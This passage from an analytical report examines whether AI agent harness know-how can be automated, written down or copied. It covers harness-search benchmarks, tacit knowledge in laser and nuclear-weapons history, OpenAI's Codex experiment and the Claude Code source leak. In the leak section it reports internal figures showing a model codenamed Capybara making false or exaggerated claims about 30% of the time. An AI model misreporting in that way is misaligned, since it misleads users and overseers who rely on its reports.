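The harness clearly helped models other than GPT-5.4 too. But AHE had used the same 89 tasks in its search, so the gains don't establish whether the harness would help with other work. On SWE-bench Verified, which the search had not used, GPT-5.4's score rose only from 75.2% to 75.6%, or two more tasks out of 500, though the agent used 12% fewer tokens.

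### A small model with exact feedback

The model that designs a harness doesn't have to be a leading one if the feedback is good enough. In one chess competition, illegal moves caused 78% of the losses by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small Google model. In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) had the same model write a harness for each of 145 text-based games. The harness checked every proposed move and prompted the model for another if it was illegal.

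The search took 14.5 rounds on average, and the finished harnesses let through no illegal moves in new test games. Across 16 two-player games, Gemini 2.5 Flash with its harnesses won 56.3% of matches against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which won 38.2%. However, each harness works for only one game. Games also provide exact feedback on which moves are illegal, and most office work doesn't provide feedback that precise.

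### Evo-Bench

*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, August 2026) measures how well models improve harnesses. The model being tested, called the proposer, starts with a minimal harness and has up to 20 rounds and 48 hours to improve it, using 160 practice tasks. DeepSeek V4 Flash always carries out the tasks. The benchmark then scores the final harness on 448 other tasks, which cover web and knowledge questions, office work and general assistance. The table shows six of the nine proposers.

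| Harness | Search | Office | General | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 11.7 | 38.4 | 48.4 | 29.7 |
| By GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.5 | 41.6 | 59.4 | 46.3 |
| By Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.5 | 39.7 | 56.3 | 45.8 |
| By GLM-5.2 | 45.4 | 39.2 | 48.4 | 43.5 |
| By Qwen3.7-Max | 36.3 | 37.8 | 59.4 | 41.5 |
| By Qwen3.6-27B | 34.8 | 38.8 | 50.0 | 39.4 |
| By Gemma 4 31B | 24.2 | 40.4 | 50.0 | 35.9 |
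| Handmade | 46.7 | 43.9 | 56.3 | 47.5 |

GPT-5.6 Sol came within 1.2 points of the handmade baseline, which combines a specialized harness for each of the three kinds of task. But about 13 points of its 16.6-point gain came from the search tasks, where the starting harness had no dedicated web tools and the proposer added them. Office scores barely changed, probably because that work depends on specialized procedures that are hard to discover. On general tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol beat the handmade harness by only two tasks out of 64.

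Huang and colleagues' choice of tasks probably makes the gains look larger than they would be on ordinary work. They ran candidate tasks in 12 trial harnesses and kept only the tasks on which better harnesses tended to score higher. The trial harnesses came from searches by four models. Three of those models then took the top three places, so the choice of tasks may also have favored them. Each proposer had only one run.

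Several proposers found a good design early and then damaged it with later edits. Most wrote invalid code or got stuck, and stopped before using up their budget. Even GPT-5.6 Sol often reacted to the total score without working out why tasks had failed. When a change helped one kind of task and hurt another, the model gave each kind its own instructions instead of finding a design that suited both. Its harness never shortened the history, and its checker approved everything.

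### Do the gains hold up on unseen tasks?

A search that reports its best score on the practice tasks will exaggerate the improvement, even if nobody cheats. Suppose ten harnesses are equally good, but chance gives each measured score a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, the highest of the ten scores will be about 3 points above the harnesses' true score. AHE reported the best of ten rounds this way, so part of its 7.3-point gain may be luck. A proposer can also write advice that suits only the practice tasks, as engineers can when they tune by hand.

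In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested AHE on tasks that were not used to search for or select a harness. They used 45 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1 for the search, 10 to select a harness and 34 for the final test. The average score of three models on the final test was 63.2% both before and after the search.

They also compared harness search with trying each task several times. Without access to the graders' tests, five rounds of search lowered the average score from 68.2% to 67.4%. Making five separate attempts and letting the model choose the best one raised it to 72.3%. This comparison isn't entirely fair to harness search, because a good harness can be reused, while repeated attempts add to the cost of every task.

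Their version of AHE was also weaker than the original. It ran five rounds instead of ten, made one attempt per task instead of at least two, and left out an agent that collects ideas from public coding agents. With 34 test tasks, the experiment could easily have missed a gain of a few points.

*Self-Harness* (2026) reports better results. Three models each improved their own minimal harness on three benchmarks, and scores on unseen tasks rose in all nine cases. The system accepts an edit only if tests show that it doesn't break tasks that already worked. This testing may explain some of the difference from Wang and colleagues' results, but the two experiments also used different models.

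Harness search did much better in long games. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar visual games in which an agent must work out the rules by playing. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 out of 100 with a fixed harness, and 77.5 when it could rewrite its instructions, memory and tools as it played, with the same limit on actions. It started from a strong handmade harness, so the gain didn't come just from adding missing basics. But the agent adapted the harness separately to each game, so the result shows that a model can adapt to the problem it is working on, not that it can design a harness for future ones.

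### More reliable or more capable?

A better harness may let an agent solve new tasks, or it may make the agent succeed more often on tasks it could already solve with enough attempts. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, distinguished the two by running each task up to 128 times. If an agent makes *n* attempts at a task and *c* succeed, the estimated chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

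pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. An agent that succeeds 5% of the time will solve a task at least once in 64 independent attempts about 96% of the time. Raising its success rate to 50% helps a user who tries once, but adds little for someone who can afford 64 attempts.

Meta-Harness improved a harness for GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model, on a test of predicting criminal charges. The model's single-attempt score rose by 25 points, putting it 16 points ahead of a model six times larger that used the original harness. With 64 attempts per task, the small model solved 56 of the 100 tasks, compared with 53 with the original harness and 60 for the larger model. Most of the gain therefore came from greater reliability, which is still useful when the first answer needs to be right.

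Sometimes the improved harness did make new tasks solvable. One question required finding the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The starting harness repeated the question as its second search and never found the right page in 128 attempts. The improved harness searched for the name it had just found, reached the page 125 times and answered correctly 122 times.

Kim and colleagues also found a clear case of overfitting to the practice tasks. In the criminal charges test, a case can have several correct labels, so the harness let the model give more than one. The harness used the same format for bank customers' questions, which have only one correct label, and the model lost marks for giving two. The mistake was easy to find in the code, unlike a similar mistake in a model's weights.

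### Can computing replace skill?

If harness search replaces skill, a newcomer can catch up by paying for the search. ADAS needs only paid access to a model and no specialized hardware, according to Hu, Lu and Clune. AHE started with a single command-line tool and outscored Codex in 32 hours. On Evo-Bench, using GPT-5.6 Sol as the proposer cost more than $500, but GLM-5.2 scored only 2.8 points lower for under $40.

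These fees exclude the cost of testing each candidate. A full Evo-Bench search can involve 4,480 attempts at practice tasks. *HarnessX* (2026), another search system, allows its proposer 100 to 175 million tokens per benchmark. An established AI company could easily afford such searches, and many startups probably could too.

Search may instead help the companies already ahead, because it works best with good tests, detailed logs and strong models. There is fairly good evidence that the tests matter. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, search without the graders' tests lowered GPT-5.4's score from 75.3% to 69.7%. A company with thousands of realistic tasks can also hold some back to check for overfitting, which is harder with only 89 tasks.

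Stronger models tend to propose better harnesses, but rivals can pay to use most of these models. On difficult work, a stronger model may also help more than a better harness. On the hardest questions in one of the tests by Kim and colleagues, none of 40 harnesses from a search let a small model match a larger model that used the starting harness. Logs are clearly useful too, but in these studies they came from running practice tasks, which anyone can do. None of the studies tested whether records of real customers' sessions lead to better harnesses.

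Models also don't reliably invent useful procedures on their own. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) compared a general agent on ARC-AGI-3 with one whose harness was designed for the games. The general agent scored lower, even with GPT-5.6 Sol. Its instructions already explained when to restart a game, but a person noticed that this rule belonged in the code. Having a script restart the game after a loss closed 34–60% of the gap.

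The results so far suggest that a newcomer can get a competent harness by paying for automated search, provided the work is easy to grade. Building a better one seems to depend more on having good tests than on spending more on search, which favors companies that already have those tests. But none of these studies tested experienced engineers with the same starting harness, tasks and time as the search, so nobody yet knows how much of the engineers' skill it replaces.

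## Which parts of the know-how are hard to write down?

Automated search can give a newcomer a competent harness. How quickly the newcomer learns the rest of the know-how depends partly on whether the people who have it can write it down.

Sociologists of science have studied this problem for half a century. Collins (2001) credits the chemist Michael Polanyi with the idea that scientists have tacit knowledge, which Polanyi summed up by saying that we can know more than we can tell. Mackenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, give the example of riding a bicycle. Most people can do it, but few can explain how, and children don't learn it from a list of instructions.

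Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes the same two sociologists, who define tacit knowledge as knowledge that people have not put into words or symbols, and perhaps cannot. The difference matters to an AI company because an engineer may be able to write down an unrecorded trick in an afternoon, but if nobody can write it down, a rival has to hire the engineer or repeat the trial and error.

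### The TEA laser

In early 1970, a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a powerful gas laser that it had kept secret for two years. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version before could build another in a few days. For *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He interviewed the scientists there, and later those at the North American laboratories that had helped them.

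Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. Every laboratory that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory that already had a working laser, or had taken on someone from one. Even then, first attempts often failed and led to more visits and calls. One group built what seemed to be an exact copy, couldn't find out why it didn't work, and gave up.

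Often the people passing on the design didn't know which details mattered. One laboratory's laser worked because of an electrical property of its transformer that people had thought insignificant, and a Canadian scientist realized this only because of previous experience. Another laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. One laboratory found this impossible, but two others built working lasers, one with electrodes filed roughly to shape and the other with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

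But some of the gaps were deliberate. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that its articles always included enough to prove the result but not enough for others to repeat it. Other scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. A failure to build the laser from articles therefore doesn't prove that the missing knowledge was tacit. The transformer and the banister rail are better evidence, because the experts there could not have written down what mattered.

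Collins's 2010 book, *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge. Relational knowledge is what people could explain but don't, perhaps because they want to keep it to themselves or don't realize that others lack it. Somatic knowledge is in the body, like knowing how to balance on a bicycle. Collective knowledge belongs to a society, and people acquire it by taking part. In a review of the book, Taber (2013) uses craft skill that sometimes passes between laboratories only when people move as an example of collective knowledge.

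Lasers are hard to copy partly because building them takes bodily skill, but building a harness takes almost none. Relational knowledge is common in harnesses, however. For example, a prompt may contain a line whose purpose nobody recorded, because everyone on the team remembered the mistake that led to it. A team's shared sense of what good work looks like is closer to collective knowledge.

### Nuclear weapons

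*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) examines whether written knowledge is enough to build a nuclear bomb. If it is, a country with the plans and the nuclear material should be able to copy a bomb easily. If tacit skill also matters, copying should take about as much work as inventing, and the copy might differ from the original.

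In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the first American atomic bomb. The Soviet team that tried to copy it took four years, slightly longer than the original project. MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* cites the team's leader as saying that its scientists still had to do all the same calculations and experiments. The British team took five years and ended up with a different design, even though it included people who had worked at Los Alamos and helped to write a manual from memory.

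Tacit skill accounts for only part of these delays, because both countries also had to produce the nuclear material, and the Soviet Union had to do so after a devastating war. MacKenzie also concedes that the first tests in other countries all seem to have succeeded. China's did, although apparently none of its designers had worked on an earlier bomb. People can therefore rebuild this kind of skill without meeting anyone who has it, but it takes a lot of work.

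MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of American weapons laboratories. The designers had computer programs of up to a million lines but said they relied on judgement to know when to trust them. One had tried to put everything into a classified textbook and failed because the knowledge was "too dynamic". A new designer took about five years to become useful. MacKenzie warns that some of this testimony was part of a campaign against a ban on nuclear testing, so the designers had a reason to stress their need for experience.

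An American experiment points the other way. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how a weapons laboratory had three young physicists, chosen because they didn't know the subject, work only from unclassified sources. They produced a design, but designing a weapon on paper doesn't test the skills needed to build it.

Unlike a laser or a bomb, a harness can be copied without a skilled machinist, and the copy does what the original does. Skill matters when someone has to change the code, for instance to suit a new model. A harness team can try a change on hundreds of tasks, while weapons designers got few full tests. So if harness builders do have tacit skill, others should be able to rebuild it much faster than a weapons designer's.

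### Secret, costly or tacit

A company may lack a rival's know-how because the rival keeps it secret, because it costs a lot to acquire, or because nobody has managed to write it down.

A secret is something a company has written down and withheld, such as the code of a closed harness. The company can sell a license to it. One leak or one dishonest employee can also give it away, and the company then loses its advantage even though it still has its copy.

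Costly assets include computing power, large test suites and records of how people use a product. A rival may know exactly what it needs and still be unable to get it, as happened to countries that lacked nuclear material. Anyone with enough money can rent computing power, but to get usage records a company has to attract users or buy a company that has them. Tests and records can also be stolen by copying files, which isn't possible with a data center.

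A company acquires tacit skill by hiring people who have it or by letting its own staff learn through practice. Stolen documents help it only a little. The company can lose the skill if experienced people leave before others have learned from them.

One piece of know-how can involve all of these barriers. Cursor's list of normal error rates for each tool and model might fit on a page, so a rival could steal it. But Cursor needed many users' sessions to measure the rates, and deciding what to do about an unusual error takes judgement.

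The table applies the distinction to the parts of a harness and to the resources for improving it. Nobody has measured most of these properties, so the entries are estimates based on how companies have adapted their harnesses to new models. Training environments are sets of automatically graded practice tasks from which a model learns by trial and error.

| Part | Main barrier | Can a rival copy it? | How fast does it go stale? | Useful without the matching model? |
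|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Secrecy, if closed | Yes, completely | Slowly for sandboxes and session logs, quickly for fixes to a model's weaknesses | Mostly |
| Prompts | Secrecy | Yes, but often without the reasons | Often with each new model | Partly |
| Tool definitions | Secrecy, often weak | Yes | When models learn different tools or formats | Partly, since models do best with familiar tools |
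| Test suites | Cost and secrecy | Yes, with access to the files | When models solve nearly every task | Yes |
| Usage logs | Cost and secrecy | Yes, but they are private and the rival needs a supply of new ones | Quickly for error rates, slowly for what users want | Partly |
| Training environments | Cost and secrecy | Yes, but using them takes a lot of computing | When the tasks become too easy | Yes, for a company that can train a model |
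| Judgement about a model's quirks | Tacit at first | Through hiring or new experiments, or from notes once someone has written them | Within months | Rarely |
| Team routines | Tacit | The description quickly, the habit slowly | Slowly | Yes |

Copying a prompt doesn't reveal why each line is there. Even the team that wrote it may not know all the reasons, as Anthropic's investigation of its own system prompt showed. Test suites become less useful as they spread, because agents can look up the answers and developers can train models on them.

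A model's quirks may be easy to describe even when they are hard to discover. In Latent Space's *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*, an interview from spring 2026, Lopopolo of OpenAI says that when his team moved from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.3, Codex had gained the ability to run commands in the background, and the new model was less likely to wait for slow ones. The team had to make its build, the step that turns code into a working program, finish in under a minute. It tried three new build tools within a week before the build was fast enough.

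Anyone can now read that lesson in two sentences. It gave the team an advantage only until others noticed the same behavior. So for this kind of knowledge, early access to a model may matter more than how hard the knowledge is to write down.

### OpenAI's experiment

The best argument that little of this know-how is tacit is that teams have to write it down for their agents to work well. A new employee can pick up a team's habits by watching colleagues, but an agent has only the text in its context and whatever it can look up. Once the know-how is in writing, others can copy it.

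Lopopolo's team put this into practice when it built a million-line product without hand-written code. It started in late August 2025 with an empty repository, the shared store of a project's files. Codex wrote the product, the tests, the documentation and the first version of its own instruction file. Over five months, the team grew from three engineers to seven and merged about 1,500 sets of changes, an average of 3.5 per engineer per day. Hundreds of people at OpenAI used the product. Lopopolo estimates that the work took about a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand.

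Lopopolo told Latent Space that for the first month and a half the work went ten times more slowly than if he had written the code himself. When Codex failed, the engineers worked out what it lacked, had it build the missing tool or write the missing document, and tried again, rather than taking over or telling it to try harder. They also let Codex operate the program through browser controls and read the program's logs, so it could reproduce bugs and check its own fixes. Eventually single runs regularly lasted more than six hours, and agents did almost all of the code review.

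The repository became the team's official record. It held design documents, plans, decision logs and quality grades for each part of the product. If the engineers settled a question in a chat, someone had to add the answer to the repository, because the agents had no other access to it. The team ran automatic checks for outdated or badly organized documents, and an agent regularly searched for passages that no longer matched the code and proposed corrections.

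Lopopolo gives an example of how one engineer's knowledge becomes a rule. If an alarm goes off because a network request has no time limit, he asks Codex to add the limit and to change the team's reliability guide to require one for every network request. When a written rule wasn't enough, the team turned it into an automatic check and included instructions for fixing the problem in the error message the agent received.

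The engineers' taste was harder to pass on. Codex imitated whatever was already in the repository, including poor code, and the team used to spend every Friday cleaning up the results. The team then wrote down rules it called "golden principles", such as using shared tools instead of writing new ones for each job. Agents now search for violations and propose repairs, most of which a person can review in under a minute.

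### Did the writing capture the skill?

The written material seems to have helped even people who had never met the team. According to Lopopolo, readers gave his article to their own agents, asked them to reorganize a project in the same way, and found that this worked very well.

The team also tested whether an agent could rebuild one of its programs from a description. OODA Loop's *An open source spec for Codex orchestration* describes the program, Symphony, which assigns an agent to every open task on a project board and leaves people to review the results. One Codex agent wrote a specification from the team's private code. A second agent, without access to that code, built the program from the specification. A third compared the result with the original and corrected the specification. The agents repeated this until the program built from the specification closely matched the original,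 and OpenAI published the specification.

That is much like what the laser builders failed to do, and it is good evidence that a team can describe a finished harness component well enough for others to rebuild it. But Lopopolo gives no measurements for Symphony or for the readers' projects, and OpenAI has a commercial interest because it sells Codex. The same kind of agent also wrote and read the specification. Two copies of a model share a great deal of background, as two physicists with the same training do, so the specification could leave that background out. Rebuilding Symphony also doesn't require the skill of deciding what to build next.

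Böckeler, in *Harness engineering for coding agent users*, is more doubtful that writing can capture everything. She argues that experienced developers bring an implicit harness to their work: they have absorbed conventions, they find a 300-line function distasteful, and they know which flaws the company tolerates for business reasons. An agent can't tell which conventions are essential and which are just habits. A harness is an attempt to make this experience explicit, but she thinks "it can only go so far".

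Böckeler's examples suggest where automatic checks reach their limit. The checks reliably catch duplicated code or missing tests, but they are much worse at catching a misdiagnosed problem or a misunderstood instruction. No check can establish that a program is correct if nobody said clearly what it should do. Böckeler also expects that when teams copy a shared harness, their versions will miss later improvements to the original, as already happens with templates for ordinary software. The copies would then lack whatever the original team learned afterwards.

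OpenAI's experiment provides some support for her view. Despite the detailed written record, the team held a 45-minute meeting every day to keep everyone informed. With seven people, that takes more than five hours of working time a day. Someone once replaced the tool that agents used to control the program without Lopopolo knowing. The meetings are only weak evidence of tacit knowledge, though, because they may have conveyed news that would be easy to write down but changed too quickly to be worth recording.

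Lopopolo's account of the hardest work is better evidence. He still spends a lot of time guiding agents through new products and difficult restructuring, and often realizes only while an agent is working that he left something out of his instructions. He could write down the missing information once he noticed it, but could not list it all beforehand. He also cautions that the agents' abilities depend heavily on how the team built its repository, and that others should not expect the same without a similar investment.

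Choosing what to write down also takes judgement. Someone had to decide that the missing time limit called for a general rule, and one of the interviewers pointed out that such a rule may need exceptions. A rival can copy the rule without learning how to choose the next one. Agents may take over some of this judgement too. Every day, the team has agents search everyone's Codex sessions for recurring problems and add what they learn to the repository.

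The experiment is therefore strong evidence that much of what a team knows about its own product can be written down. It is weaker evidence about tuning a harness for a new model, since the team was mainly using Codex to build something else. When a team writes down its tacit knowledge but doesn't publish it, that knowledge becomes a secret. The company is then less likely to lose it when the seven engineers leave, but a thief can download the repository in minutes.

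### What would show that the tacit part is large?

A direct test would have teams of equally able engineers adapt the same harness to an unfamiliar model. Every team would get the full code, prompts, tests and logs, and the same computing budget. Half the teams would also include someone who had tuned that harness before. Sharing the materials and equalizing the budget would rule out secrecy and cost as explanations for any difference between the two groups, much as Fuchs's papers removed most of the secrecy for the Soviet team.

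The tacit part of the know-how would be large if the teams with an experienced member still produced clearly better harnesses after several months, and small if the other teams caught up within days. A further group, made up only of agents with the same documents, would show how good a harness agents could build from the written material without human engineers.

The test would need many teams, because engineers differ in skill, and enough unseen tasks to detect a modest gap. Nobody appears to have run one. The Symphony exercise comes closest, but it tested copying a finished program rather than adapting one.

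Staff departures could provide evidence of tacit skill without an experiment. If most of a harness team left but its code, tests, users and computing stayed, and the company then took much longer to tune the harness for the next model, the loss of tacit skill would be a likely explanation. Something similar happened at the American weapons laboratories during the three-year pause in nuclear testing that began in 1958. Some senior staff left, and MacKenzie reports that those who remained came to trust their computer models too much. When testing resumed, one test showed that they had badly underestimated the effects of aging on many weapons.

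A rival's improvement after hiring an experienced engineer would be harder to interpret, because the engineer might bring secrets as well as skill. It would be stronger evidence that skill mattered if the rival already had the code and the tests but improved only after the engineer arrived.

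## How easily does harness know-how pass between companies?

On March 31, 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code. Rivals could read the whole harness, but they did not get its engineers, its users or the models it was built for. This makes the leak a rough natural experiment on how much the code is worth by itself. Companies also learn from each other through open releases, engineering blogs, shared standards, hiring and takeovers.

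### What the leak exposed

Anthropic distributes Claude Code in a compressed form that is hard to read, but version 2.1.88 also contained a file meant for internal debugging. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code*, this file pointed to an archive on Anthropic's cloud storage that held the full source code, about 500,000 lines in nearly 2,000 files. An Anthropic spokesperson called the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach" and said it had exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials.

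*Inside Claude Code* describes much of the design. The agent has more than 40 tools, each with its own permission check. Its memory has three levels: a short index always in the context, notes the agent opens when needed, and transcripts it can search. Compaction has three stages. The harness first shortens old tool output. When the conversation approaches the context limit, it summarizes the latest session. Finally, it compresses the entire conversation, then adds back recently used files, current plans and relevant skills.

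The code also revealed unreleased features, such as an assistant that keeps working while the user is away, and some internal measurements. One version of a model codenamed Capybara made false or exaggerated claims about 30% of the time, compared with 16.7% for an earlier version. Outsiders normally have to discover quirks like this for themselves.

*Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the model's weights did not leak. Usage logs apparently didn't either, if the spokesperson was right about customer data. None of the published accounts mentions training environments, which a program on a customer's computer doesn't need. It doesn't need most test suites either, and companies rarely ship them to customers. *Anthropic's Spectacular Hypocrisy on Code, Copyright, and the Public Domain* (galratner) quotes an outside developer who found "zero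 tests" in 64,464 lines, but this is weak evidence because those lines are only an eighth of the code.

Rivals had ways to learn about Claude Code before the leak, which makes the experiment less clean. An early version had exposed its source in February 2025, and outside developers had since reverse-engineered parts of the program. Anyone could also place a proxy between Claude Code and the model to read the text it sends, as Polar does for training. So the leak mostly helped competitors learn faster what they could already have found out with enough effort.

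### Copies and rewrites

Developers copied the code across GitHub, the main site for sharing software, within hours. By the time Anthropic removed the package, they had made more than 40,000 copies. Anthropic sent GitHub a copyright notice covering a network of about 8,100 repositories. It later narrowed the notice to one repository and 96 copies, according to APH Networks' *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak*.

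By then, Sigrid Jin, a developer in Korea, had also used OpenAI's Codex to rewrite the harness overnight in another programming language, Python. O'Reilly's *Who Owns the Code Claude Wrote* reports that the result, Claw Code, collected 100,000 GitHub stars (users' bookmarks) in a day. It describes a rewrite of the entire program, while *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* mentions only the core architecture.

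Stars measure interest, and nobody seems to have published a test of whether the rewrite works as well as the original. A fair test would run the same Claude model in both harnesses on the same tasks. So far, the rewrite shows only that an agent can reproduce a harness's general structure in a night, not that it can match the performance. The project has since moved to a third language, Rust, and UltraWorkers' *Claw Code* links to a record of that version's progress.

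Kilo's *Claude Code Source Leak* quotes a Reddit user who had Codex search the leaked code to find out why Claude Code was using so many tokens, and who claimed to have found and patched the cause. Kilo sells a competing product, and the user's claim is unconfirmed, but it is plausible because Claude Code had a bug at the time that caused cache misses.

It isn't clear what a rival may legally do with the code. Copyright protects how a program is written and not the ideas behind it, but a close translation into another programming language can infringe. Copyright in the United States also requires a human author, and Claude wrote most of Claude Code. A large company has good reason to keep the leaked files away from its engineers, although it can't stop them from reading about the design in the news.

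### What rivals adopted afterwards

In *Harness Engineering: Anatomy, Architecture, and Evolution of Coding Agents*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) studied the source code of eight harnesses in April and checked again in July for changes. For Claude Code, they had only the leaked version from March.

They found a lot of imitation between harnesses. Claude Code has hooks, which are points where a user's own script can run, such as just before a tool call. By July, Codex had hooks with the same names and could import a user's old Claude Code sessions and settings. OpenHands had adopted Claude Code's plugin format and its way of dividing the prompt so that more of it stays in the cache.

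Most of this copying didn't require the leak. Users write hooks and plugins themselves, so they have to know the names and formats. A rival that copies these makes switching easier for Claude Code's customers, since their scripts need fewer changes. How Claude Code divides its prompt is less visible, but it shows up in the requests the program sends.

Barbaste and colleagues also report that several features spread between April and July. The number of harnesses that load tool descriptions only when the model needs them rose from one to three, as did the number that save checkpoints of a user's files. These counts exaggerate the spread, because the sample grew from eight harnesses to eleven. Mistral's harness already saved checkpoints in April, and the two others that did so in July were new to the sample. Codex did add delayed loading of tool descriptions in that period, but Barbaste and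 colleagues describe this elsewhere as an independent development.

Codex also gained a voice interface and a background process that organizes the agent's memories, both of which resemble unreleased features in the leaked code. The timing is consistent with copying, but both are fairly obvious ideas, and OpenAI might have been working on them already.

Harness builders also borrow openly from projects that never leaked. Comments in the source code of Hermes, an independent harness, credit OpenCode for its method of matching edits, Codex for its approvals, and two other projects for smaller ideas. So Claude Code's rivals would probably have copied much of what they did even without the leak.

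### Did the leak hurt Claude Code?

There is no sign that the leak did much damage, but the evidence is poor. Users were already complaining in March about faults in Claude Code that Anthropic later traced to its own changes. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 about two weeks after the leak, and by July Codex had settings for several newer OpenAI models, up to the GPT-5.6 family. Any customers who switched between the two products that spring could have done so because of the faults, the new models, the price or the leak.

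The advantage from reading the leaked code would also have faded. By July Anthropic had reached version 2.1.206, 118 version numbers after the leaked one. Barbaste and colleagues warn that the program has changed considerably since the leak. Someone who copied the March version and did nothing more would have missed all the later tuning for new models.

Axios predicted that the leak would give competitors "a free engineering education" without sinking Anthropic. The second part has held up. In August, reports on SpaceX's purchase of Cursor still named Anthropic and OpenAI as the companies SpaceX had to catch in AI coding. The leak evidently wasn't enough for a company well behind to catch up, though it may have helped smaller teams whose progress nobody tracked.

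### Open releases

OpenAI has made the code of its Codex harness public, whereas Anthropic tried to take back the code of its own. Chen explains that OpenAI built an interface for the harness partly because other companies, including JetBrains and Apple's Xcode team, wanted to put it inside their own programming tools. Some of these partners can adopt a newer version of the harness without updating their own product, so they get OpenAI's improvements, such as better compaction, without having to learn how to make them.

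A company can also build its own harness from another company's open release, as Alibaba did when it built Qwen Code from Google's Gemini CLI. But the owner can stop sharing. Google announced in May 2026 that it would replace Gemini CLI with the closed-source Antigravity CLI, and it ended Gemini CLI's service for consumers on June 18. Anyone can keep using the published code, but they no longer get Google's latest work on it for free.

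A public repository may also leave out important parts. OpenAI now runs Codex's compaction service on its own servers. It also sends Codex's instructions for each model from there, so it can retune them on the day it releases a model, without waiting for users to update. Codex's code grew from 621,000 lines to about 1.12 million between April and July, so a company that maintains its own version has many changes to keep up with.

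### Blogs and shared standards

Anthropic published four long articles on building agents between December 2024 and September 2025. It advised developers to write the agent's loop themselves instead of using a general-purpose framework, give the agent a few well-designed tools, and let it search for code when it needs it. Barbaste and colleagues examined eleven harnesses and found that the developers of each had written their own loop. None of the harnesses searches code with embeddings, a common method of searching by meaning.

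This agreement could mean that the whole industry learned from the articles, or that the same problems led everyone to the same answers. Barbaste and colleagues leave the question open. Either way, these basic design choices are not secret. Blog posts usually leave out the testing behind these choices, such as the failed versions or the size of each gain.

Standards spread conventions even faster. Eight of the eleven harnesses support MCP for connecting outside tools, and nine can use skills in the format Claude Code uses. Six support ACP, a newer standard that lets one program control another company's agent. OpenHands uses ACP to run Claude Code, Codex or Gemini CLI inside its own product. A company that does this benefits from a rival's harness without learning how to build one. Chen cautions that standards covering many harnesses tend to support only the features those harnesses share.

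### Hiring and trade secrets

Hiring should be the best way to get unwritten know-how, as it was for the laser laboratories. It is also the hardest to study, because companies rarely publish what they learn from new engineers.

Under American trade-secret law, people can generally take their skill and experience to a new employer, but not confidential code or documents. This distinction is hard to apply to harnesses. For example, an engineer might remember that a certain model stops early when its context window is nearly full. That fact may be confidential when the engineer leaves and common knowledge a month later, so a court case about it could easily continue after the secret has lost its value. No prominent trade-secret suit over an agent harness seems to have addressed this problem.

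The law also stops protecting a secret once it is widely known. That may be one reason Anthropic responded to the leak with copyright notices, which are also much quicker than a lawsuit.

### SpaceX buys Cursor

A company can avoid some of these problems by buying the whole team. In April 2026, three weeks after the leak, SpaceX got the right either to buy Cursor for $60 billion later in the year or to pay $10 billion for the companies' joint work, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Has Deal for Right to Acquire Cursor for $60 Billion* (2026). SpaceX had recently merged with xAI, the maker of the Grok models. On June 16, Soni and Sophia's Reuters article *SpaceX locks in $60 billion Cursor deal to close gap with rivals* reported that SpaceX was going ahead with the purchase and would pay entirely in stock. The purchase took effect on August 14, according to a regulatory filing cited in Advisor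 Perspectives' *SpaceX Completes Its $60 Billion Cursor Acquisition* (2026).

SpaceX had an enormous supply of computing power, which Cursor wanted for training models, but its AI business had few business customers. Cursor had a popular coding product and the engineers who tuned it. The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal* says the two companies had already worked together on Grok 4.5, released in July, and that Cursor presented Grok 4.6 in August as an early example of what they could build together. SpaceX therefore acquired a harness team and also had it work on the model, as OpenAI does in co-training.

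SpaceX's $60 billion also bought customers, revenue, usage data and a well-known brand, so it isn't simply the price of know-how that nobody could get from leaked or open code. SpaceX paid with shares that had jumped in value after its stock-market debut, and Fortune (2026) argues that in theory the deal cost Elon Musk almost nothing. Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story*, an opinion piece by an AI engineer, nevertheless interprets the deal as a bet that the layer around the model is worth at least as much as the model.

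Still, SpaceX could have downloaded the Codex harness for free, and xAI released its own harness in May, so the purchase is good evidence that SpaceX's managers thought they needed more than code. It doesn't show which of the other things they were paying for, or whether they were right. The Next Web points out that businesses were moving to free harnesses that send work to cheaper models, which is a reason not to pay so much for such a product.

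### Is the code scarce, or the matching model?

Labs may release their harnesses openly because the code isn't worth guarding. Others can copy it in hours or rewrite it in a night, and good free alternatives already exist. If so, a lab loses little by publishing its harness and gains bug reports, outside contributions and goodwill.

The other explanation is that the model is the valuable part, so a lab loses little by giving away the harness code. Every task run in Codex with a GPT model brings OpenAI revenue, so a free harness helps sell the model. If OpenAI also trained that model to work in Codex, a rival that copies the harness and uses a different model gets only part of the benefit.

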